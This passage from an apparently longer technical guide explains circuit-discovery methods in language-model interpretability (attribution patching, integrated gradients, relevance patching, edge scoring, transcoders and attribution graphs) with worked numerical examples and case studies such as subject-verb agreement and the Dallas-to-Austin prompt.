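Attribution patching is the simplest estimate for step 4. Treat $m$ as a function of a single node's value $a$, with everything downstream recomputed. The first-order Taylor expansion around the node's value on the original prompt is

$$m(a_{\text{patch}}) \approx m(a_{\text{clean}}) + \nabla_a m\big|_{a_{\text{clean}}}(a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{clean}})$$

Moving $m(a_{\text{clean}})$ to the left gives the estimated indirect effect:

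$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}_{\text{atp}} = \nabla_a m\big|_{a_{\text{clean}}}(a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{clean}})$$

Two forward passes give the two values for every node, and one backward pass gives all the gradients. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) applied the same formula to the edges between attention heads and MLPs.

The estimate assumes that the gradient stays the same all the way from the clean value to the patched one. Take a metric that depends on one feature through a ReLU:

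$$m = \mathrm{ReLU}(2f - 1)$$

Suppose $f$ is 1 on the original prompt and 0 on the altered one. Then $m$ falls from 1 to 0, so the true effect is −1. The gradient at $f = 1$ is 2, so attribution patching estimates the effect as 2 × (0 − 1) = −2. This is twice the true effect because the ReLU reaches zero at $f = 0.5$, and lowering $f$ further does not change $m$.

The result is worse in the opposite direction, when $f$ is 0 on the original prompt and 1 on the altered one. The true effect is then +1, but the gradient at $f = 0$ is zero, so attribution patching gives 0 and leaves the feature out of the circuit.

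In Pythia-70M, Marks and colleagues found that attribution patching accurately estimated the effects of most features and error terms, but underestimated effects in the layer-0 MLP and the early residual stream. They used integrated gradients for their experiments.

### Integrated gradients

Instead of relying on the gradient at one end, integrated gradients averages it along the way from one value to the other. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced the method for measuring how much each input to a network contributes to its output. For a single node the result is exact, by the fundamental theorem of calculus:

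$$m(a_{\text{patch}}) - m(a_{\text{clean}}) = (a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{clean}})\int_0^1 \nabla_a m\big|_{\alpha a_{\text{clean}} + (1-\alpha)a_{\text{patch}}}\, d\alpha$$

A computer replaces the integral with an average over $N$ points. Marks and colleagues use $N = 10$, with $\alpha = 0, 0.1, \dots, 0.9$:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}_{\text{ig}} = (a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{clean}})\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\alpha} \nabla_a m\big|_{\alpha a_{\text{clean}} + (1-\alpha)a_{\text{patch}}}$$

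In the ReLU example, these points are $f = 0, 0.1, \dots, 0.9$. The gradient is 2 at the four points above 0.5 and 0 at the other six (taking the gradient at the kink to be 0), so the average is 0.8 and the estimate is −0.8. With more points, the share above 0.5 approaches one half, the average approaches 1, and the estimate approaches the true −1. With only ten points, the choice of endpoint matters. Arora and colleagues include the clean end and leave out the patched one, which in this example puts five points above 0.5 and happens to give an estimate of exactly −1.

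The result is exact when each node is moved separately, but that would be as slow as activation patching. A faster method moves all the features of a dictionary along the path together and computes all their gradients at each point, but then only the total is exact. For example, the neuron from the first section has a bias of −1 and two features that each push it up by 0.6, so it outputs 0.2. Removing either feature takes the output to zero, a true effect of −0.2. Integrated gradients gives each feature −0.1, which adds up to the effect of removing both. Attribution patching gives each −0.6.

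*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* calls this property of adding up "completeness". It has nothing to do with the completeness score of a circuit.

Moving two nodes together doesn't work if one is downstream of the other, because the downstream node would also change in response to the upstream one. The number of backward passes therefore grows with $N$ and with the number of stages in the model that depend on one another. Pythia-70M has 13 such stages: the embeddings, then two in each layer, first the attention and MLP outputs (which run in parallel) and then the residual stream. With ten points per stage, this takes about 130 backward passes, compared with one for attribution patching.

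Arora and colleagues describe a variant that needs less compute. It moves the token embeddings from one prompt to the other and computes the rest of the model's activations from them, so the same $N$ passes score every node, however deep the model is. But nodes don't change evenly along this path. The variant multiplies a node's average gradient by its total change, so the score can be wrong if most of that change happens over a short stretch. An older method called conductance, which recent benchmarks don't use, avoids this by multiplying the gradient at each step by how much the node changed during that step.

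### Relevance patching

Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, return to a single backward pass but change what it computes. Relevance patching, or RelP, has the same form as attribution patching, with a coefficient $\rho$ in place of the gradient:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}_{\text{RelP}} = \rho_a\,(a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{clean}})$$

The coefficient comes from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older way of explaining a network's predictions. It starts from the output score and distributes it backwards through the layers, with rules designed to keep the total the same. In code, RelP leaves the forward pass alone and freezes part of each nonlinear operation in the backward pass:

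| Operation | Rule for the backward pass |
|---|---|
| LayerNorm or RMSNorm | Hold the divisor constant |
| GELU or SiLU, which multiply $z$ by a smooth gate between 0 and 1 | Hold the gate constant |
| Linear map | Use the ordinary gradient |
| Attention | Hold the attention pattern constant |
| Product in a gated MLP | Halve the gradient |

SiLU illustrates the second rule. It multiplies its input $z$ by a gate, $\mathrm{sigmoid}(z)$. At $z = 2$, the gate is 0.88 and the output is 1.76. The true gradient is 1.09, because raising $z$ also raises the gate. RelP uses 0.88, the slope of the line from the origin to the current point. If patching takes $z$ from 2 to 0, the output falls by 1.76. RelP predicts this exactly, while attribution patching predicts a fall of 2.18.

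Attribution patching can be more accurate than RelP for a smaller change. From $z = 2$ to $z = 1$, the true effect is −1.03, while attribution patching gives −1.09 and RelP gives −0.88. The two methods agree for an active ReLU because the line from the origin has the same slope as the function, so RelP would also give −2 in the ReLU example above.

#### The half rule

Llama, Qwen and Gemma models use gated MLPs, which compute two linear functions of the input, put one through SiLU or GELU, and multiply the results entry by entry. Once the gate inside SiLU is treated as a constant, each entry is a product of two linear functions. Suppose the two factors are 2 and 3. Backpropagation assigns 6 to the inputs of the first factor, because removing it would reduce the product by 6, and another 6 to the inputs of the second. The total is 12, twice the real output. The half rule halves the gradients,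 which brings the total back to 6. Without it, a path through five gated MLPs would get 32 times its proper score.

Arora and colleagues prove that RelP with the half rule satisfies the adding-up property of integrated gradients, without averaging over points. But a correct total doesn't guarantee that each feature's share is correct. If a feature supplies the whole second factor and none of the first, removing it lowers the product by the full 6, but the half rule credits it with 3.

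#### How well RelP works

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both single-pass methods with exact activation patching on 100 pairs of IOI prompts. They tested eight models at three sites each: the residual stream, the attention outputs and the MLP outputs. RelP correlated better with activation patching in 23 of the 24 cases. The biggest gain was for the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, where the correlation rose from 0.006 to 0.956. In Qwen2-7B, the largest model, RelP reached only 0.55 to 0.62. The gains for attention outputs were smaller in most models. These experiments didn't use the attention rule from the table, but Arora and colleagues do, so papers may compute "RelP" scores differently.

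These correlations are for the outputs of whole components, and the evidence for SAE features is weaker. On Pythia-70M, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found that RelP gave circuits about as faithful as those from integrated gradients with ten steps, and somewhat better ones when they left out the attention and MLP error nodes. On Llama 3.1 8B, Arora and colleagues found that RelP slightly improved circuits of MLP-output features but not those of residual-stream features, and that it helped much more with neurons. So the main reason to use RelP on features is its speed.

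The choice of scoring method can change the circuit a great deal. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* built circuits for six tasks in five models with both RelP and the embedding variant of integrated gradients. For the same task, the two methods' circuits of attention heads and MLP blocks had a Jaccard overlap (shared nodes divided by all nodes in either circuit) of only 0.23, and their neuron circuits had an overlap of 0.16. Integrated-gradients circuits of heads and MLP blocks for two different tasks overlapped more, at 0.56. The study also built circuits of SAE features for Gemma-2-2B, where the two methods agreed better on how consistent and how task-specific the circuits were.

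### Scoring the edges

A node's score covers every route from that node to the output, while an edge's score should cover only the effect through one downstream node. Let $u$ be the upstream node and $d$ the downstream one. The simpler case is an edge from the residual stream to an attention or MLP output that reads it, or from such an output to the next residual stream. Marks and colleagues score it as

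$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}(u \to d) = \nabla_d m \cdot \nabla_u d \cdot (u_{\text{patch}} - u_{\text{clean}})$$

From right to left, the factors are the change in $u$, the change in $d$ per unit of $u$, and the change in $m$ per unit of $d$. Suppose patching lowers a plural-subject feature from 4 to 0, an MLP feature falls by 0.5 for each unit the plural-subject feature loses, and the metric falls by 0.3 for each unit the MLP feature loses. The edge's score is then 0.3 × 0.5 × (−4) = −0.6.

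An edge from one residual stream to the next needs a correction. The upstream feature influences the downstream one directly, because the stream carries it forward, but also through the attention and MLP features in between. Those routes already have edges of their own. To avoid counting them twice, Marks and colleagues subtract them:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}(u \to d) = \nabla_d m \left(\nabla_u d - \sum_{i} \nabla_{i} d\,\nabla_u i\right)(u_{\text{patch}} - u_{\text{clean}})$$

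where $i$ runs over the intermediate nodes. Say $d$ changes by 0.5 in total per unit of $u$. An MLP feature in between changes by 0.5 per unit of $u$, and $d$ changes by 0.2 per unit of that MLP feature. The route through the MLP accounts for 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, which leaves 0.4 for the direct edge.

If the sum includes every feature and error term in between, all that remains is what the residual stream carries forward unchanged. For an active ReLU feature, this is the dot product of the direction that $u$ writes and the direction that $d$ reads, the same kind of input-independent weight as between two transcoder features.

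Error nodes appear in both formulas. In these circuits they have incoming and outgoing edges, whereas in the attribution graphs of Ameisen and colleagues they have only outgoing ones. A feature's activation is a single number, but an error term in Pythia-70M is a vector with 512 entries, and finding how $u$ affects each entry would take 512 backward passes. The formula needs only the effect of $u$ on a weighted sum of the entries, with $\nabla_d m$ as the weights. Marks and colleagues therefore compute the weights in one backward pass, hold them constant, and backpropagate from the weighted sum in a second.

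All the gradients in the edge formulas are computed on the original prompt. An edge's score therefore has the weaknesses of attribution patching, even if integrated gradients was used to score the nodes at both ends.

### Results on subject-verb agreement

Marks and colleagues tested the algorithm on four sentence structures, using pairs of prompts that differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural.

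| Structure | Example prompt | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents | are | is |
| Within a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | like | likes |
| Across a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | does | do |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | have | has |

The last two are harder because another noun comes between the subject and the verb. A model that matched the verb to the nearest noun would often get them wrong.

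On Pythia-70M, fewer than 100 feature nodes accounted for most of the behaviour, averaged over the four structures, while circuits of neurons needed about 1,500 nodes to account for half. On Gemma-2-2B, the figures were about 500 feature nodes and 50,000 neurons. The "neurons" here are coordinates of activation vectors, a baseline that Arora and colleagues consider unfair.

Marks and colleagues also made the test easier for the features by leaving the first third of the model intact and testing only the rest of the circuit. They did this because features in early layers tend to respond to particular words, and a feature for "parents" is no use on a test prompt about teachers. The scores therefore measure how well the circuit handles number once the early layers have processed the words, but not whether it explains that early processing.

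Error nodes further complicate the comparison because one error node can carry far more information than one neuron. When Marks and colleagues removed all the error nodes from the residual stream, the circuit's performance dropped severely, and adding more features couldn't fully restore it. Removing only the attention and MLP error nodes did less damage. Some of the model's information about the subject's number must therefore be in parts of the residual stream that the features don't capture.

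Features have a clearer advantage over neurons on completeness. Ablating only a few feature nodes eliminated the model's performance on the task, even with every error node left in place. Doing the same with neurons required ablating hundreds in Pythia-70M and thousands in Gemma-2-2B.

Features in the circuits were also easier to interpret than features in general. The 30 strongest features from the circuit for agreement across a relative clause received an average score of 62 out of 100 from the raters, compared with 53 for random features. Neurons chosen in the same way scored 30.

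#### The relative-clause circuit

The most detailed example is the Pythia-70M circuit for prompts such as "The girls that the teacher sees", which should continue with "have". Marks and colleagues describe two pathways:

- Features at "girls" detect that the subject is plural, and these promote plural verb forms in general.
- The second pathway also starts with the plural features at "girls". Other features detect that a relative clause has begun, and later that it has ended. At the last word of the clause, attention brings in the information about the subject, and features there promote "have".

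The circuit for prepositional phrases shares over 85 per cent of its features with the circuit for relative clauses, so the model seems to handle "near the cars" and "that the teacher sees" similarly. The circuits for the two easier structures have less in common with the relative clause circuit. Gemma-2-2B has similar pathways, plus a kind of feature that Marks and colleagues did not report in Pythia-70M. It becomes active at a noun and stays active until the end of the noun phrase, which keeps the subject's number available at every word in between.

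This account is easy to follow, but it covers only part of the behaviour. Marks and colleagues set the threshold high so that they could label every node by hand, which left a circuit of 86 nodes. Its faithfulness is 0.21, meaning that almost four fifths of the preference for the correct verb disappears when only this circuit is left running. The 223-node circuit for Gemma-2-2B has the same faithfulness. The missing part could come from weaker features with the same roles, or from a mechanism that the diagram doesn't show at all.

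Here, 86 nodes reach a faithfulness of only 0.21, even though fewer than 100 account for most of the behaviour on average. Either this structure is much harder than average, or faithfulness rises steeply at around that size. In both cases, the faithfulness reported for a circuit should be that of the exact graph a researcher has interpreted, since a larger version may score far better.

### Choosing inputs, metric and thresholds

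Paired prompts are better when a good pair exists. A node with the same value on both prompts gets a score of exactly zero, which removes most of the dictionary. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, only 10,700 to 31,100 of the 425,984 features in Gemma-2-2B's residual-stream dictionaries received a nonzero score on a given pair. The two prompts should have the same number of tokens so that their positions line up.

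When there is no natural pair of inputs, Marks and colleagues set $a_{\text{patch}}$ to zero in all the formulas. They did this for thousands of behaviours found automatically by clustering text, and for SHIFT, a method that edits a classifier by deleting features from its circuit. The scores are then no longer limited to features that differ between two paired inputs. On "The parents", for example, a feature that indicates an upcoming verb now gets a score, though it has nothing to do with grammatical number.

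The difference between two answers' logits works well as the metric, provided the answers differ in their first token. It is linear in the logits, so the final softmax adds no nonlinearity. When there is a single correct answer and no obvious wrong one, Marks and colleagues use the negative log-probability of the correct answer. The gradients of this metric shrink as that probability approaches 1. If the correct token has a probability of 0.95, the gradient with respect to its logit has a magnitude of only 0.05, so attribution patching can give low scores to features the model depends on. Integrated gradients reduces this problem because the correct token's probability falls along the path.

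KL divergence, which measures how far the output probabilities have moved from the original ones, does not work with attribution patching. Syed and colleagues explain that it is zero for the unaltered model and can never be negative. The unaltered model is therefore at a minimum, where every gradient is zero.

#### Thresholds and averages

Thresholds are in the units of the metric. Marks and colleagues use $T_N = 0.1$ and $T_E = 0.01$ for the two harder agreement structures and double both for the easier ones. For a log-probability difference, an effect of 0.1 changes the ratio between the two probabilities by about 10 per cent. These values may not suit another model or task, so it makes more sense to try a range of thresholds, plot faithfulness and completeness against the number of nodes, and choose a size from the plot.

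Averaging scores across prompts before thresholding can hide nodes. A feature that scores +0.3 on half of the prompts and −0.3 on the other half averages zero and is dropped. Syed and colleagues average the absolute scores instead, which would keep it. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* counts how often each node ranks highly, and keeps those in the top 10 per cent on at least half of the prompts.

That rule failed on IOI in Gemma-2-2B. It selected 256 features, and ablating all of them left the model's accuracy at 100 per cent. But ablating the top 10 per cent of features for each prompt lowered the log-probability of the correct name by 12 to 20, enough that the model would almost never produce it. The study concludes that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that pick out the right name vary from prompt to prompt. When averaging over a task, it therefore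 helps to check a few single-prompt circuits as well.

#### Compute cost

| Method | Passes needed for one pair of prompts | Result for the ReLU example |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | One forward pass per node, plus two | −1 (exact) |
| Attribution patching | Two forward, one backward | −2 |
| Integrated gradients on features | $N$ forward and backward per stage of the model | −0.8 with $N = 10$ |
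| RelP | Two forward, one backward | −2 |

Integrated gradients takes little enough compute to use in a model as small as Pythia-70M, but single-pass methods are more practical in larger models, and plain attribution patching may be good enough. Arora and colleagues compared methods in Llama 3.1 on a public benchmark of circuits made of heads and MLPs. The score measures how far faithfulness is from 1, averaged over circuit sizes, so lower is better. Attribution patching and RelP tied at 0.08, two versions of integrated gradients scored 0.10 and 0.16, and random circuits scored 0.74.

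Exact patching is still useful once gradients have narrowed down the candidates. Checking 100 remaining nodes takes only 100 extra runs per pair. Syed and colleagues used attribution patching to discard most of the edges in a small model that completes Python documentation, then tested the rest with activation patching. This recovered the known circuit better than attribution patching alone.

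## Tracing connections through MLP layers

Marks and colleagues compute edge scores from gradients, so each score holds only for the prompts used to compute it. A weight that held for every prompt would describe the model itself. The residual stream allows such weights because it only adds vectors, but MLPs are nonlinear and do not allow them.

### Why SAE features have no fixed weight across an MLP

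Suppose one SAE decomposes the vector $\mathbf{x}$ that enters an MLP and another decomposes the MLP's output. An earlier feature has activation $f$ and adds to $\mathbf{x}$ along the direction $\mathbf{v}$. A later feature reads the output along the direction $\mathbf{r}'$, which gives it a score $z'$ (its value before the activation function). Leaving out normalisation, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial z'}{\partial f} = \mathbf{r}'^{\top} W_2 \; \mathrm{diag}\big(\sigma'(W_1\mathbf{x} + b_1)\big) \; W_1 \mathbf{v}$$

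Everything here is constant after training except the middle factor, which contains the slope of every neuron. For ReLU, the slope is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if it isn't. Which neurons are active depends on the whole of $\mathbf{x}$, and therefore on every other feature that enters the MLP.

A made-up MLP with two neurons shows how much this matters. Features A, B and C have activations $a$, $b$ and $c$, and

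$$n_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(a + 3b - 2), \qquad n_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(a + 3c - 2), \qquad z' = 2n_1 - n_2$$

When $a$ is 1, a small increase in $a$ has four possible effects:

| Other active features | Change in $z'$ per unit of $a$ |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| B, at 1 | +2 |
| C, at 1 | −1 |
| B and C, both at 1 | +1 |

If the four cases are equally common, the average is +0.5, which is wrong in all four. A real MLP has thousands of neurons, and Dunefsky and colleagues note that an SAE feature typically combines very many of them.

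### The transcoder solution

A transcoder replaces the MLP's neurons with features, so the nonlinearity no longer lies between one feature and the next. Replace every MLP with a transcoder. The stream that enters a later transcoder is then a sum:

$$\mathbf{x} = \sum_i f_i \mathbf{v}_i + \text{(embedding, attention outputs and constants)}$$

where $i$ runs over all the features of the earlier transcoders. A later feature computes its score by taking the dot product of $\mathbf{x}$ with its encoder direction $\mathbf{r}'$ and adding a bias. The dot product of a sum is the sum of the dot products, so

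$$z' = \sum_i f_i\,(\mathbf{v}_i \cdot \mathbf{r}') + \text{(the same for the other terms)} + b'$$

The direct effect of feature $i$ is therefore $f_i\,(\mathbf{v}_i \cdot \mathbf{r}')$, the product given in the first section. If the activation is 2.0 and the dot product is 0.3, feature $i$ adds 0.6 to the later feature's score. On another prompt, the activation might be 5.0 and the contribution 1.5, but the dot product would still be 0.3.

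A transcoder also contains a ReLU, but Ge and colleagues explain that this one is acceptable because it acts on the features themselves, whereas an MLP's ReLU acts on uninterpretable neurons between the two features. The edges in a transcoder are therefore linear, and the nonlinearity is inside the nodes. The ReLU still determines whether a contribution has any effect. For example, the same edge contribution of 0.6 leaves the later feature active at 0.1 if everything else adds up to −0.5, but leaves it at zero if everything else adds up to −0.9.

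The formula covers only the direct route through the residual stream. Attention heads can also carry a feature's output to other positions, and normalisation rescales the later transcoder's input. Both effects depend on the prompt. In *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces circuits in the image generator FLUX.1[schnell], attention lies between the transcoders, so the graphs remain specific to a prompt. *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025) applies the formula beyond language, to models of biological cells.

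Fixed weights make it possible to study a feature without looking at any text. Dunefsky and colleagues multiply a feature's encoder direction by the embedding of every token in the vocabulary. The resulting scores, which they call a de-embedding, show how strongly each token would directly activate the feature. For one feature in the first layer of GPT-2 Small, the top tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", so the feature probably responds to Eastern European surnames.

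The researchers tested the approach by picking features at random and trying to work out what they meant without seeing the text. For one feature in the ninth layer, they traced the inputs back to a semicolon at the current position and, earlier in the text, an opening bracket, a surname and a year. They guessed that the feature responds to semicolons in citations. When they then looked at the text, the feature's top examples included "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)".

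### Building an attribution graph

Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) to turn these edges into a graph of everything active on a prompt. They first built a full replacement model by replacing the outputs of all the MLPs with the CLT's reconstructions. With their largest CLT, the replacement for an 18-layer research model matched the original's most likely next token on 50 per cent of prompts. They used only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80 per cent confidence, so easy tokens don't inflate the figure. Errors build up from layer to layer because later features are computed from a residual stream that earlier errors have already changed.

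Half is too low for explaining a particular answer, so the graph describes a local replacement model, built for one prompt. Unlike the full replacement model, it adds back the difference between the MLP's true output and the CLT's reconstruction at every layer and position. It also freezes the attention patterns and normalisation scales at their values in the original model.

| | Full replacement model | Local replacement model |
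|---|---|---|
| MLP outputs | CLT reconstruction | CLT reconstruction plus a fixed error term |
| Attention patterns and normalisation scales | Computed afresh | Fixed at the original model's values |
| Output on the prompt | Same top token about half the time | Identical to the original |
| Response to an intervention | Can differ | Can differ |

The local model's match is exact by construction. Even a useless CLT would achieve it, because the error terms add whatever the features miss. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local model to a Taylor approximation, which equals the function at one point and diverges from it elsewhere. They measured the divergence by changing features in both models. One layer later, the resulting changes pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the normalised squared error was already about 0.4. The discrepancies grew considerably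 over further layers.

#### Nodes and edges

The graph has four kinds of nodes: token embeddings, active features, error nodes and the logits of likely next tokens. An edge from a source $s$ to a target $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \big(W^{\ell_s \to \ell}_{\text{dec},s}\big)^{\top} J_{\ell}\, W^{\ell_t}_{\text{enc},t}$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation. The sum is there because a cross-layer feature writes to several MLP outputs before the target reads the stream. $J_{\ell}$ carries each of those vectors to the target's layer and position, either straight along the residual stream or through attention heads with frozen patterns.

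Suppose a source feature at layer 3 and a target feature at layer 6 are at the same position. If we ignore attention and normalisation, $J_{\ell}$ is the identity. The source writes to layers 3, 4 and 5. Suppose the dot products of its decoder vectors for those layers with the target's encoder direction are 0.3, 0.1 and −0.05. They sum to 0.35, so if the source's activation is 2.0, the edge weight is 0.7.

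One backward pass from a target gives all of its incoming edges, so the compute needed grows with the number of active features. In the local replacement model, these edges add up exactly to the target's score, apart from any bias. The graph doesn't show why an attention head attended to particular positions, because the attention patterns are frozen.

#### Pruning by indirect influence

A feature can matter a great deal without a direct edge to the output, so pruning has to take indirect paths into account. Ameisen and colleagues replace every edge weight with its absolute value and divide by the target's total, so that each node's incoming edges sum to 1. If $A$ is now the matrix of these shares, the influence along paths of every length is

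$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

Suppose a logit has incoming edges of 3 from feature F and −1 from feature G. The method discards signs, so F's share is 0.75 and G's is 0.25, even though G lowers the logit. F gets half of its input from a token and half from an error node, while G gets all of its input from the token. The token's influence on the logit is therefore 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.625, and the error node's is 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375.

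The token's 0.625 is also this graph's replacement score, the share of influence that starts from the prompt rather than from errors. The 18-layer model completes the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via" with "telephone". On this prompt, a graph from the CLT had a replacement score of 0.61, while one from per-layer transcoders with the same number of features scored 0.37. Their completeness scores, which give partial credit, were almost the same, at 0.80 and 0.78.

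By default, pruning keeps the nodes that account for about 80 per cent of the influence on the output, then, among the remaining edges, those that account for about 98 per cent of the influence. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. Stricter settings leave much more unexplained. For one acronym prompt, going from 236 nodes to 27 lowered the completeness score from 0.87 to 0.58.

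The last step is to group related features into supernodes. In the acronym example from the first section, three features are active on "Digital", and they respond to the word in different cases and contexts. For this prompt, all that matters is that the word starts with D, and all three promote the same later features, so Ameisen and colleagues merge them into one supernode. They tried clustering features automatically, but no method produced all the groupings they needed, so the diagrams in their papers depend partly on judgement. They also deliberately leave out "boring" features, such as those that only indicate that the prompt is a maths problem.

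### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Its introductory example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model could do this in two steps, by first identifying the state as Texas, or it could have memorised a connection between Dallas and Austin.

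In the graph, features for Dallas activate a group of features related to Texas. Features for the word "capital" activate "say a capital" features, which promote the names of capitals. The Texas and "say a capital" features then raise the score of "Austin", both directly and through a group of "say Austin" features. A shortcut edge also connects the Dallas features to the "say Austin" features.

All of this describes the local replacement model. Lindsey and colleagues tested whether Claude works the same way by changing the features in the original model. They first inhibited each group by setting its features to a negative multiple of their usual activations. Inhibiting the Texas features weakened the "say Austin" features. Inhibiting the "capital" features weakened "say a capital", and the model then answered "Texas". That answer makes sense if the model still identifies the state but is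 no longer pushed toward naming its capital.

They also replaced the intermediate step. They ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas, found the features for California, and inserted those into the Dallas prompt while inhibiting the Texas features. The model answered "Sacramento". Similar swaps also worked:

| City in the other prompt | Features inserted in place of Texas | New answer |
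|---|---|---|
| Oakland | California | Sacramento |
| Savannah | Georgia | Atlanta |
| Vancouver | British Columbia | Victoria |
| Shanghai | China | Beijing |
| Thessaloniki | Byzantine Empire | Constantinople |

The swaps are stronger evidence for the two-step account than the inhibition is. Damaging almost any important part of a model can make the right answer less likely, but after the swaps the model gave a specific new answer that the account predicts. Some swaps, mainly those with places that aren't US states, needed larger activations, so the features for those places may fit the mechanism less well.

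The experiments don't show how much the two-step route contributes compared with the shortcut. Ameisen and colleagues add that a direct edge is almost certain to pass this kind of test because, with attention frozen, intervening on one feature changes the next through the same weights that produced the edge. The test is informative about effects further along the chain, which here include the effect on the answer.

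### Replicating a known circuit

Nobody knew the right circuit for the Dallas example in advance. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* describes a test on a task whose mechanism other researchers had already worked out using different methods. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", GPT-2 Small must continue with a number above 11. Earlier work found MLP neurons that raise the scores of later years and lower those of earlier ones.

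Dunefsky and colleagues had already tried transcoders on this task. In the layer 10 MLP, which the earlier work had singled out, a handful of transcoder features recovered most of the model's performance, while matching them took many more neurons. But performance dropped sharply when they added the 24th feature, which raised all the years about equally.

Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) with 589,824 features on 100 million tokens. An average of 79 features were active per token, and the replacement model matched GPT-2's top token 59 per cent of the time. Goodfire then built a graph for the 1711 prompt, selected the most influential features, and measured which years each one promotes as the starting year varies.

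Several of the top features are active just before large numbers in ordinary text, but their effects on the task are less consistent. The feature with the strongest edge to "18" promotes years above 12, and especially those above 60, almost regardless of the starting year, so it would promote 62 even after 1790. Another works only for starting years from 6 to 14, and a third only for 11. One influential feature promotes small numbers, the opposite of what the task requires.

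Other features had no counterpart in the earlier work. One promotes even numbers after odd ones and is also active on the "and" in "pros and cons", so it may represent opposites in general. Another promotes multiples of five.

The CLT yielded relevant features without any experiments designed for the task, but these features look more like a collection of special cases than the neurons did. Goodfire selected features from one prompt, which may have included irrelevant features that averaging over many prompts would remove. They also measured each feature's effect separately, but the combined effect of several features could depend on the starting year even if no single feature's effect does.

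#### Tools

Goodfire had to write their own code to build the graph, and they displayed it with the interface that Ameisen and colleagues released under an open licence. The open-source library circuit-tracer now builds attribution graphs for several open models, and Neuronpedia, a website for browsing features, hosts a circuit tracer that runs in a browser.

Training a new CLT is the compute-intensive step. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that it takes 210 hours on an H100 graphics processor to train a CLT with two million features on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, and about 3,800 hours to train one with five million features on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. They also say the same method can give useful graphs with per-layer transcoders, or even plain neurons.

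### Can a CLT skip steps that the model takes?

The Copenhagen example in the second section suggested that a CLT's short graphs may leave out steps that the model really takes.

Suppose a model's first MLP turns "Dallas" into "Texas" and its second MLP turns "Texas" into "Austin". A faithful CLT would use a Dallas feature that writes "Texas" and then a Texas feature that writes "Austin". But a single Dallas feature could write "Texas" to the first MLP's output and "Austin" to the second's. The reconstruction would be just as good, but the graph would show no edge from Texas to Austin.

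The sparsity penalty favours the single feature. Each feature adds $\tanh(c\,\|\mathbf{W}\|\,a)$ to the penalty, where $a$ is its activation and $\|\mathbf{W}\|$ is the combined length of the vectors it writes. Suppose $c\,a = 1$ and every vector has length 1. Two features that write one vector each add 2 × tanh(1) = 1.52. One feature that writes both vectors has a combined length of $\sqrt{2}$, so it adds tanh(1.41) = 0.89.

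A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can reproduce a network's outputs without reproducing the circuit that computes them. This happened with a small network built by hand so that the correct circuit was known. The network's first layer computed whether $a$ differs from $b$ and whether $c$ differs from $d$, and its second layer checked that both were true. A CLT trained on this network reconstructed every output using only first-layer features, which acted as a lookup table for the possible inputs. The original network does need its second layer, since removing the only neuron there destroys the answer.

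In language models the evidence is less direct. A CLT for GPT-2 Small had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while per-layer transcoders trained in the same way had similar numbers in every layer. In Gemma-2-2B, the two kinds of dictionary led to different explanations of how the model recites the word "sell" in the MIT software licence. The per-layer transcoders had general features for lists of present-tense verbs, and inhibiting these changed the model's answer to "selling". The CLT had no such features, and its graph looked like pure memorisation.

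There are several replies:

- The hand-built network has only 16 possible inputs, so a lookup table is cheap. In a language model, "Dallas" should lead to "Austin" only when the question is about a capital. A CLT that skipped the Texas step would need features for many combinations of city and question, and its dictionary is limited.
- Nobody knows the true circuit in Gemma. The CLT might be right about memorisation, and the per-layer transcoders might add steps that the model doesn't use.
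- If the shortcut gives the right output on every input, it may not matter that the steps differ. This is a weak reply when the purpose of the graph is to find out how the model reached its answer, and a shortcut that works on the training data can still fail on unusual inputs.
- Ameisen and colleagues hope that training on varied text, and requiring the CLT to match every layer's output and not just the final one, makes such differences less likely. When they compared responses to interventions, CLTs and per-layer transcoders were about equally faithful in direction.

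The Dallas graph came from a CLT and contained the Texas step, so CLTs don't always remove intermediate steps. But they may remove some, so a CLT graph without an intermediate step is poor evidence that the model doesn't take one. A useful check is to build a second graph from per-layer transcoders, then intervene on any step that appears in only one graph.

Changing the CLT might also help. One proposal is to apply a separate penalty to what a feature writes to each layer, which would remove the discount in the calculation above. In an informal trial on Qwen 3, this made little difference to how evenly the active features were spread across layers. Another proposal is to let each feature write only to the next few layers, which would also reduce the compute needed for training.

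### Virtual weights and interference

An attribution graph uses fixed weights but describes only one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues also looked at the weights alone, calling them virtual weights. The virtual weight between two CLT features is the dot product of the target's encoder direction and the sum of everything the source writes before the target reads the stream. In the example with layers 3 to 6, it is 0.35.

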